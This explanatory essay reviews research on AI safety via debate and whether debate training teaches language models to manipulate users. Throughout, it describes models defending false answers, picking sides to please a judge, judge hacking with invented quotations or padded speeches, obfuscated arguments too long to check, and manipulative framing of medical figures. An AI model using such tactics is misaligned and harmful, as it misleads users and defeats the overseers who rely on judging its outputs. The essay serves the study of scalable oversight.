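# Does training AI models to win debates make them manipulate users?

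## What is debate training, and what could carry over to users?

AI safety via debate is a method of training AI models in which two models argue about a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, which earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. They reasoned that a judge who hears both sides is more likely to find the truth than one who hears a single confident answer.

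Debate training also rewards a model for convincing a judge, and the same model may later serve as an ordinary assistant. Users of an assistant usually hear only one side, with no opposing model to object, and the model might use on them some of the persuasive habits it learned in debate. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to debate and then measured how it treats ordinary users. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from related experiments, and whether it applies depends on what debate training involves and what might carry over.

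### The debate game

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. The answers may agree. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

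In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. It follows one line of objections to a point the judge can settle, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali.

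Alice and Bob are usually copies of one model, an arrangement called self-play. This keeps the two sides evenly matched, because when the model gets better at finding flaws, so does its opponent.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a current language model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The model plays both generator and critic. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and argues that it is wrong. A smaller model, which the researchers never update, acts as judge and votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the remainder, so six votes for the generator give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles update the same weights, and each takes roughly half of every training batch. The model reasons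 before it writes, and neither the judge nor the opposing role sees that reasoning. The researchers also penalise critiques that exceed a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

In the 2018 proposal, debate is used only during training, so afterward the model can give its answer without debating. Users would see Alice's opening answer and nothing from Bob. But when the generator and the critic share weights, as in the DeepMind experiment, the model that talks to users has also spent about half of its debate training attacking other answers.

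It also matters whether a debater chooses its side. In the 2018 proposal, each agent picks its own answer, so none has to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that convincing the judge would come to mean bringing out subtle counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship". Later experiments have not all worked this way. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest case against whatever solution it saw. They report that earlier training experiments gave debaters the wrong answer to defend half the time. A model trained with assigned answers gets direct practice in arguing for falsehoods, which the original design was meant to avoid.

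### Why anyone would train a model this way

A person can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them, and others that are too hard to demonstrate by recognising a good result. Irving and colleagues were concerned with a third kind of task, where a person cannot tell whether a result is good because its flaws are too subtle to spot. A second model can point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real, so the first model should be able to answer, and so on.

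They made the intuition precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can run only quick checks. If one model offers an answer x to a question q and H checks it, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These questions make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect players can lead the same judge to the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe to be far larger than NP.

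For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and Alice splits it again. After about thirty splits, they are only disputing whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

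For ordinary questions, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question. Whether real debates lead judges to the truth is a separate question from how debate training affects the model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, raises the doubt most relevant to persuasion, which is whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

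Developers want debate training for tasks with no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues give summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. Developers can also train on such tasks by having a judge score one model's output, but the model then tends to learn the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy (agreeing with people to please them), bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges reward in error. Most assistants already learn from the approval of a person or a model, so the alternative to debate is seldom free of persuasion. A fair test of debate therefore has to measure whether it leaves a model more manipulative than that ordinary training would.

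The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the consultant with no opponent. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique in which people's ratings supply the reward. They argue that if raters cannot tell true from false, this technique will train models to sound truthful rather than be truthful. Consultancy makes the dishonesty explicit by sometimes assigning the consultant a wrong answer to defend. In a milder variant, open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that the judge in open consultancy was equally convinced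 whether or not the consultant had chosen the correct answer.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. It includes honest argument, which an assistant should be capable of. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies persuasion by the means it uses. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

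A shopper might ask a model whether to buy an extended warranty for a washing machine. If the model compares the price of the warranty with the chance and cost of a repair, it is persuading rationally, even if it argues hard for one option. If it claims without evidence that nearly everyone who declined the warranty regretted it, the same recommendation becomes manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues list this technique as social conformity pressure, and here it also involves a falsehood.

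Manipulation can be harder to detect when it involves no false statements. Suppose a patient is choosing between two operations with the same death rate, and the model reports that nine in ten patients survive one and that one in ten die in the other. Both statements are true, but El-Sayed and colleagues note that people respond differently to survival rates and mortality rates, so the wording steers the patient towards one operation for no medical reason. On their definition, this is manipulation if it is likely to degrade the patient's decision. In a debate, a judge who only looks for false statements would miss it, though an opponent might catch it.

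Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. They add that arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow are not rational persuasion, even if they are sound, and border on manipulation. This is relevant whenever experts argue in front of a layperson.

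They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even when the resulting choice turns out well, while honest argument can end badly, just as a nutritious meal can harm a child if the person serving it doesn't know of an allergy. Their output definition depends on a text's likely effects, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the model intended. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but describe manipulation as a process intended to get around a person's capacity to reason. The 2024 definition is easier to apply to a language model because anyone can examine the text.

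El-Sayed and colleagues suggest one possible remedy for manipulation is to train AI debaters to flag it in other systems, partly because human raters may fail to notice it or may even rate it favourably. They did not test this, but it means the same training could plausibly make a model better at both manipulating people and exposing manipulation.

### Three things that could carry over

Persuasive ability, meaning how far a model can move beliefs when it tries, is one thing that could carry over to users. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures it in debates by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a debater's answer. One debater counts as more persuasive than another if it wins more than half the time across debates in which the two swap sides. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so a win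 for a false answer counts the same as a win for a true one. Outside debates, researchers measure changes in people's attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, who prepared for an average of eight paid hours. The debaters moved participants' views on policy by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

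Such figures describe models whose task is to persuade. They don't measure propensity to persuade, which is how often a model tries to change beliefs when nobody asked it to. A model could get better at persuading without trying to do it more often, just as a barrister can learn to argue in court without arguing more at home. A model could also argue with users constantly and convince none of them.

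Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence that these are separate. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they counted how often a Google model used manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, finance and health, and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. However, their propensity measure is narrower than the one that matters for ordinary assistance, because the model had a covert goal even in the milder of their two conditions. There, the researchers omitted the instruction to use manipulative cues and told the model not to deceive, but still told it which way to steer participants.

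The last thing that could carry over is a specific method the model may have learned for winning debates, such as inventing evidence, quoting selectively, projecting authority or burying an opponent in objections. A method can carry over even if training has not made the model more capable in general or given it a goal of persuading people. For instance, if citing sources has reliably won debates, a model might cite a non-existent source when answering a plain factual question, because it has learned to include citations in its answers. Experiments would have to establish which methods trained debaters actually learn.

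The effect on users depends on both what carries over from debate training and which tasks it carries over to. A company might ask a debate-trained model to write fundraising letters, which is another persuasion task. The model has been told to persuade, so it needs only ability or useful methods. Transfer to ordinary assistance is a bigger step, because a user who wants a contract summarised or a tap repaired has not asked to be persuaded. Debate training would harm that user only if the model tried to persuade them unasked or used debating methods in plain answers. Finding that debate training improves fundraising letters would be almost no test of whether this happens.

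*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study of models arguing for and against positions they hold, presents its findings as relevant to everyday interactions with users and to the subtle manipulation of behaviour. This connection is plausible, but it is inferred from debates, which have a different listener.

### How a user's position differs from a judge's

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI described debate as a source of training signal, with no guarantee that the resulting behaviour would hold up under distributional shift, a change between the situations a model trains on and those it meets in use. Going from debating before a judge to talking with users is a shift of this kind.

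The largest difference from debate is that no opponent challenges the assistant. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. Like that judge, the user can ask follow-up questions but has to think of them. If Alice leaves out the passport problem, a traveller who has never heard of it will not ask about it.

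A judge also expects advocacy. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges knew that one of the two answers was wrong and began with roughly even odds. An ordinary user starts out trusting the assistant, often with good reason, since assistants are right far more than half the time on many kinds of question. But that trust makes a false or slanted answer more likely to be accepted than it would be in a debate.

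Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the source text exactly, and told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues let debaters include certified extracts of up to 250 characters in a 750-character turn. These safeguards work because the debates concern a known story. They do not stop a debater from choosing extracts selectively, and Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates don't use such a tool. Users can look up a source, and some assistants link to theirs, but users have to do the checking themselves, which they may have come to the assistant to avoid.

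A debate judge's only job is to decide what is true. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each round by which they prolonged the session. Before that deduction, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored about −0.15, and a judge who put 50% on it scored −1. A user may instead want a decision, a draft, comfort or an end to a tedious task, and nobody scores the user's beliefs afterwards. Zhang and colleagues try to give users some of the judge's discipline by having them run small checks. For example, a conference organiser who is told that a schedule has no clashes can pick one of its J requirements at random and test it. If the schedule does contain a clash, a single check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Few everyday questions can be divided this neatly into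 separate checks.

The last difference is that debates are short, while conversations with an assistant can run for weeks. Khan and colleagues capped a whole debate at 900 words, and sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000. Irving and colleagues counted short statements as a protection, since a single short sentence seemed unlikely to take over a person's judgement and the opposing debater could point out the attempt. El-Sayed and colleagues worry about persuasion in steps too small to notice, adjusted to what the user has already revealed. A debater who meets a judge for three rounds has little chance to practise this, so debate training may not teach slow manipulation well. It also gives no practice in resisting it.

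### One question about a medicine

Suppose a medicine for preventing first heart attacks has been tested in one good trial. Of 1,000 people on a placebo, 20 had a heart attack within five years, compared with 15 of 1,000 on the medicine. Serious bleeding affected 10 people on the placebo and 16 on the medicine. The question is whether a healthy sixty-year-old should take the medicine.

In a debate, Alice says yes because the medicine cuts heart attacks by a quarter, which is true, since there were five fewer out of 20. Bob replies that a quarter here means five people in a thousand, and that six more people in a thousand bled seriously. Alice can fairly answer that a heart attack may be worse than a bleed, and they go on to dispute how severe the bleeds were. If she invents a second, larger trial, Bob can say that it does not exist, and if the judge has a quotation tool, she will have no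 verified extract to show. If Alice gets two of the eight votes, she receives 0.25 and Bob receives 0.75. Over many such debates, opening with only "a quarter fewer heart attacks" becomes weaker than opening with all four numbers. If the model learns this, debate training helps users, because its first answer already addresses what Bob would have said.

But if Bob misses the bleeding figures, or the judge prefers a simple claim, the percentage argument wins and training reinforces it.

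The same model later works as an assistant. A 60-year-old woman tells it that her father died of a heart attack and asks what the medicine does. The model could give her the four numbers and suggest that she ask a doctor about her own risk of bleeding. It could instead tell her that the medicine cuts heart attacks by a quarter, that bleeding is uncommon, and that with her family history she would not want to take chances. Nothing in that second answer is plainly false, but she asked for information rather than a case for the pill. She has no reason to suspect that figures are missing, and nobody is there to supply them.

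If debate training makes the model more likely to argue for the pill when she asked only what it does, a propensity to persuade has carried over. If the model has no particular recommendation but still reports the benefit as a percentage and the harm as an adjective, a method has carried over, and the answer may be manipulative under the 2024 definition whatever the model's aim. Greater persuasive ability could leave this conversation unchanged and show only when someone else supplies the aim. For example, a manufacturer might put the model on its website with instructions to recommend the medicine, and the chat would look the same to her.

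## Do more persuasive debaters help judges reach the truth?

If skill helps the true side of a debate more than the false side, judges will make fewer mistakes as debaters become more persuasive, and rewarding persuasion will also reward truth. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly with models prompted, rather than trained, to debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate when the judges could check the evidence, but results were mixed otherwise. Even the good results come from judges who heard both sides.

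### Why the true side might have the advantage

Irving and colleagues argue that a liar in a debate has to keep inventing new claims. In their example, Alice and Bob debate whether a photograph the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob claims it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain that away, and each explanation gives Alice something new to attack, until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which she can show the judge. The researchers played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play.

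"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used software in place of people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two players then took turns revealing pixels, one honest and the other arguing for a wrong digit, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its story during the game, the six-pixel figure was only 74.4%. The liar also had to choose among real pixels and could not invent any, so the experiment shows that an honest player can beat selective evidence but does not test fabrication.

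The 2018 paper also gives reasons why the advantage might disappear with human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A debate follows a single line of objections, so Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The subject may matter as well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy. In debates about restaurants or immigration policy, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

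### Arguments too large to check

The first serious trials with people exposed a different weakness. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people in every role. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

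Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the case. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim. This led to another trick, in which debaters used the vagueness of 250-character statements to claim they had meant whatever was convenient.

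Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot talk to one another, so a dishonest debater must settle every detail in advance or risk giving contradictory answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge. In complexity-theory terms, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. The team reports that it also seemed to help in practice.

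Cross-examination does not help when an argument is too large for either debater to understand. Elizabeth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose Bob supports a wrong answer with a 200-step derivation that has one false step. Alice knows from her own work that the answer is wrong, but she cannot tell which step is false. Bob may not know either, so questioning him reveals nothing. Alice may pick one step for the judge to inspect, but she can do no better than guess at random, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview of safety methods. She would have a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false step. Otherwise, the judge would see a sound step and give Bob the win.

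The prime-counting debate avoids this because Bob can always tell which half of the range contains the error. The theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters have limited ability to find errors. A judge could distrust long arguments, but some true answers need them. If such cases are common, making both debaters more skilled would not make verdicts more accurate, and a debater rewarded for winning might learn to make its arguments hard to search for errors.

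The debate experiments so far provide little evidence of how common obfuscated arguments are. Michael and colleagues left it to future debates on harder questions to test whether such arguments are an obstacle in practice. Their own debates were about short stories, so an opponent who had read the story could usually look for a passage that contradicted a false claim.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

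Michael and colleagues describe two early studies of debates about such stories, in which one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In their own study, longer debates between skilled people worked better, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024 by selecting for persuasiveness. They asked questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), offering the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could read the story, but judges could not. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the debating model wrote N versions of its argument for each turn and another model, which also had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. They also tried critique and refinement, in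 which a model writes several criticisms of a draft and the debater uses the most helpful one to revise it, but this produced less persuasive debaters. Neither method uses the correct answers or changes the debating model's weights.

When GPT-4-Turbo debaters could choose from sixteen versions of each argument, model judges reached the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without help, model judges scored 48% and human judges 60%. With a single consultant, they scored 54% and 78%. A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate made up a good part of the accuracy that model judges lost by not reading it.

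To isolate the effect of persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made by applying different amounts of selection to four models. They rated the debaters with Elo, the system used in chess. Debaters earned higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the gap was wider for better debaters. Each debater then faced a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate on debates between weaker models.

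The same selection had the opposite effect with consultants. As the number of versions rose, those arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve the case for wrong ones, partly through deceptive approaches. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore helped judges only when they also heard an opponent.

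The mistakes of human judges help to explain the difference. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong verdict (12% of debates and 22% of consultancies). In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant, who quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that contradicted it. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly. A more skilful debater would choose better quotations, but a more skilful consultant would only make the key evidence harder to get.

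Part of the true side's advantage came from the quotation tool. When the researchers removed quotations, leaving only arguments, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because an advocate for a wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the wrong side on balance. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

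The models' reluctance to lie may account for another part. Debaters defending wrong answers often conceded, and the researchers revised their prompts to reduce this. They caution that debate may be unsuitable for deceptive models, since the models they used had been trained in ways that favour honesty. If reluctance to lie weakened debaters defending false answers, training them to win with such answers could narrow the gap. Best-of-N sampling cannot test this because it only chooses among responses the model would already write.

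### An advantage for truth or for belief

A debater who defends a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* studies this distinction using questions with no agreed answer, mainly moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four models each of 300 questions five times, and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model's position stayed the same. They treated that position as the model's belief. The models then debated one another before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective.

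Models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. This fits the idea that lying is harder, but the same pattern could arise if the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares many of the debaters' opinions. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, for and against its belief. It rated the arguments against the model's belief higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. So the side GPT-5 rated higher was not the side that tended to win, and a judge who rewards polish could favor arguments that the debater does not believe.

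If debaters have an advantage because they believe their side, rather than because it is true, then debate is reliable only when their beliefs are accurate. Two copies of a model share their mistakes, so the copy that has to argue against a shared mistake would be at the same disadvantage as a liar.

The study also gives reason to doubt that debaters who choose their own side, as Irving and colleagues intended, will choose honestly. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views clashed with the model's and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, in a dilemma about duty and revenge, a model that put duty first would read that the judge believed in vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge, giving up their own view to improve their chances of winning.

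### When the judge sees the same evidence

Khan and colleagues gave their debaters passages the judge could not see, so debate could help simply by delivering them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, published later in 2024, tested whether debate also helps a judge who lacks ability rather than information. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

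Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every task. This is a low bar, because a consultant with an assigned answer argues for the wrong one half the time. Debate was clearly better than having a judge answer alone when the article was hidden from the judge, but gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the improvement was smaller than in the earlier work. Best-of-N sampling had little effect, although it had mattered a lot in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

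The study also introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other argues against it. The judge was slightly less accurate in open debate than with a consultant who picks an answer freely if the chosen answer was right, but much more accurate if it was wrong. This suggests that an opponent makes a judge less likely to reward a model's honest mistakes, but also slightly more likely to reject correct answers.

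*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares hiding an article from the judge with using a weaker model as the judge, two ways to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Hiding the article leaves the judge's reasoning intact and gives researchers a clearly defined gap to study. A weaker model may reproduce other aspects of the gap in ability, but it may reason too poorly about the arguments, which would make its verdicts a very noisy training signal. Its weaknesses may also differ from those of people supervising a superhuman system.

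Experiments with newer models have shown more precisely when debate helps a judge who can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers software can check. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the proposed solution was correct. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither role required a model to defend something it thought false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

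The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right. Across five pairs of debater and judge, the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three and made no significant difference in two. The gains were largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, though one of the Qwen pairs did as well under the main prompt. In the pairs that improved, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

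Elasky and colleagues suggest that two conditions explain the difference, though with only five pairs they offer this as a hypothesis. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors. Those judges also checked much less once a critic had joined, and treated its objection as testimony to summarise. The researchers also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, since a single independent critique provided almost all of the benefit.

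On this account, a critic helps when it knows more than the judge and says something the judge can verify. A critic that became more convincing without becoming more accurate would not meet the first condition, and might make the judge less likely to verify what it says.

### Judges who arrive with opinions

Most judges in these experiments began with no view about the story or puzzle. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who already had one. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general view of their topic. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and so expect that American policy in the 1970s concerned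 only exploratory research. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The study's 507 human participants were split across five conditions, so each figure comes from only a fraction of them. The debate group also started ten points lower, which may explain some of its gain, so the final gap of about nine points is a fairer guide to how much debate added.

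A final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported for human judges. The tasks differ in many ways, including that Khan's debaters could prove what a story said, while here the reader mostly had to take the debaters' word. Pooling the votes of small groups and weighting them by confidence helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting group members discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

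The results for model judges were uneven. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues then instructed judges to hold either correct or mistaken general views. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its view was correct, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and less accurate when its view was mistaken, from 13.1% to 8.1%. It seems to have used whatever in the debate supported its initial view. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% when its view was mistaken.

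The researchers also formed panels of model judges that discussed a debate before giving a verdict. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a judge who was alone in holding the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in holding the mistaken view. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. The researchers think the first result may challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is weak evidence against debate itself, because the judges were talking to one another and yielding to the majority, but it does show that judges can give up a correct view more often than a mistaken one. The results from model judges are the more worrying ones for debate training, because the DeepMind experiment used a small model judge to provide the reward.

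### Tactics that work for either side

A judge with no opinion about the question can still have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four tactics in debates about detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to set an early framing that later evidence would have to overcome, include logical fallacies, use professional-sounding jargon, or be longer. They applied each tactic to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

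The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. All four had an effect in this direction, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Speaking order had a larger effect than the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

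Two features of the design limit what the 8.6 points can show. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the sample overrepresents tactics that work. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object that a speech was padded or an inference fallacious. Such objections are the main protection debate is supposed to offer, and the effect might be smaller if the opponent could answer.

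Both sides could also use the tactics. If both used them equally well, the effects on the verdict would tend to cancel, and accuracy might hardly change. But the reward would still favour whichever debater used them better, whether its answer was true or false. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use these tactics and did not study whether training teaches them. If it does, both debaters could learn to use jargon and padding without any sign of it in the judge's accuracy.

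### A more accurate judge and a worse-informed reader

This example with invented numbers shows how judges can become more accurate while users become easier to mislead. Suppose each speech has a strength, the amount by which it moves a listener's log-odds that an answer is correct. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and log-odds of 1 mean about 73%.

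Before debate training, the speech for the true answer has a strength of 1.0 and the speech for the false answer 0.5. A judge who hears both speeches, starting at even odds, ends with log-odds of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the true answer, or a 62% chance of choosing correctly. Training raises the true speech to 2.5 and the false speech to 1.5, so the log-odds rise to 1.0 and accuracy to 73%. The true speech has gained 1.5 and the false speech only 1.0, which is the advantage that Irving and colleagues hoped for.

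Now suppose a reader with no opinion asks the model a question and gets only the false speech. If the reader takes it at face value, their log-odds for the false answer equal the speech's strength. Although debate worked as intended, training leaves this reader worse off, because it raises that strength from 0.5 to 1.5 and the probability they give the false answer from 62% to 82%.

A debate judge's accuracy depends on how much stronger the true speech is than the false one, while a reader who sees only one speech is swayed by the strength of that speech alone. A stronger false speech therefore misleads the lone reader further, even if the true speech has improved more, so a developer cannot tell from judge accuracy how persuasive the model has become when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. As the same kind of selection for persuasiveness intensified, judges became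 more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, where they hear from only one model.

The same training helps readers who get the true speech, raising their belief in the true answer from 73% to 92%. The average effect on users depends on how often the model argues for something false. If it does so for one reader in ten, average belief in the true answer rises from 70% to 85%. If it does so for half of them, the gains and losses almost cancel, and if it does so more often, training leaves readers worse informed on average. A good assistant is wrong far less than half the time, so most readers would gain, but the one in ten who gets the false speech can't tell that it's false and now believes it more firmly.

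This example assumes that a speech persuades a user as strongly as it persuades a judge, and that users trust it completely. If a reader gave half weight to everything the model says, their belief in the false answer would rise from 56% to 68%. This scepticism reduces the damage, but it also makes the reader slower to accept a true speech, because a reader who cannot tell true speeches from false ones has to discount both.

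## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Models trained to debate have usually become better at winning. Some learned to quote more evidence or point out real gaps in a solution. Others learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, for example with invented quotations or very long speeches. Training can strengthen either tendency more than selecting among a model's drafts can.

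### Better debaters, same judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train models to win debates. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model based on Anthropic's Claude 2 read the passage, and each argued for a different answer before a judge who could not read it. Earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to respond to each other's arguments, so each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's.

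The judge was also a model, which gave each option a raw score, called a logit, before choosing an answer. The difference between the two logits shows how strongly the judge favoured one side. Training added this difference to the winning debater's reward and subtracted it from the loser's. A debater therefore got a larger reward for winning clearly than for winning narrowly, and no extra reward for defending the correct answer.

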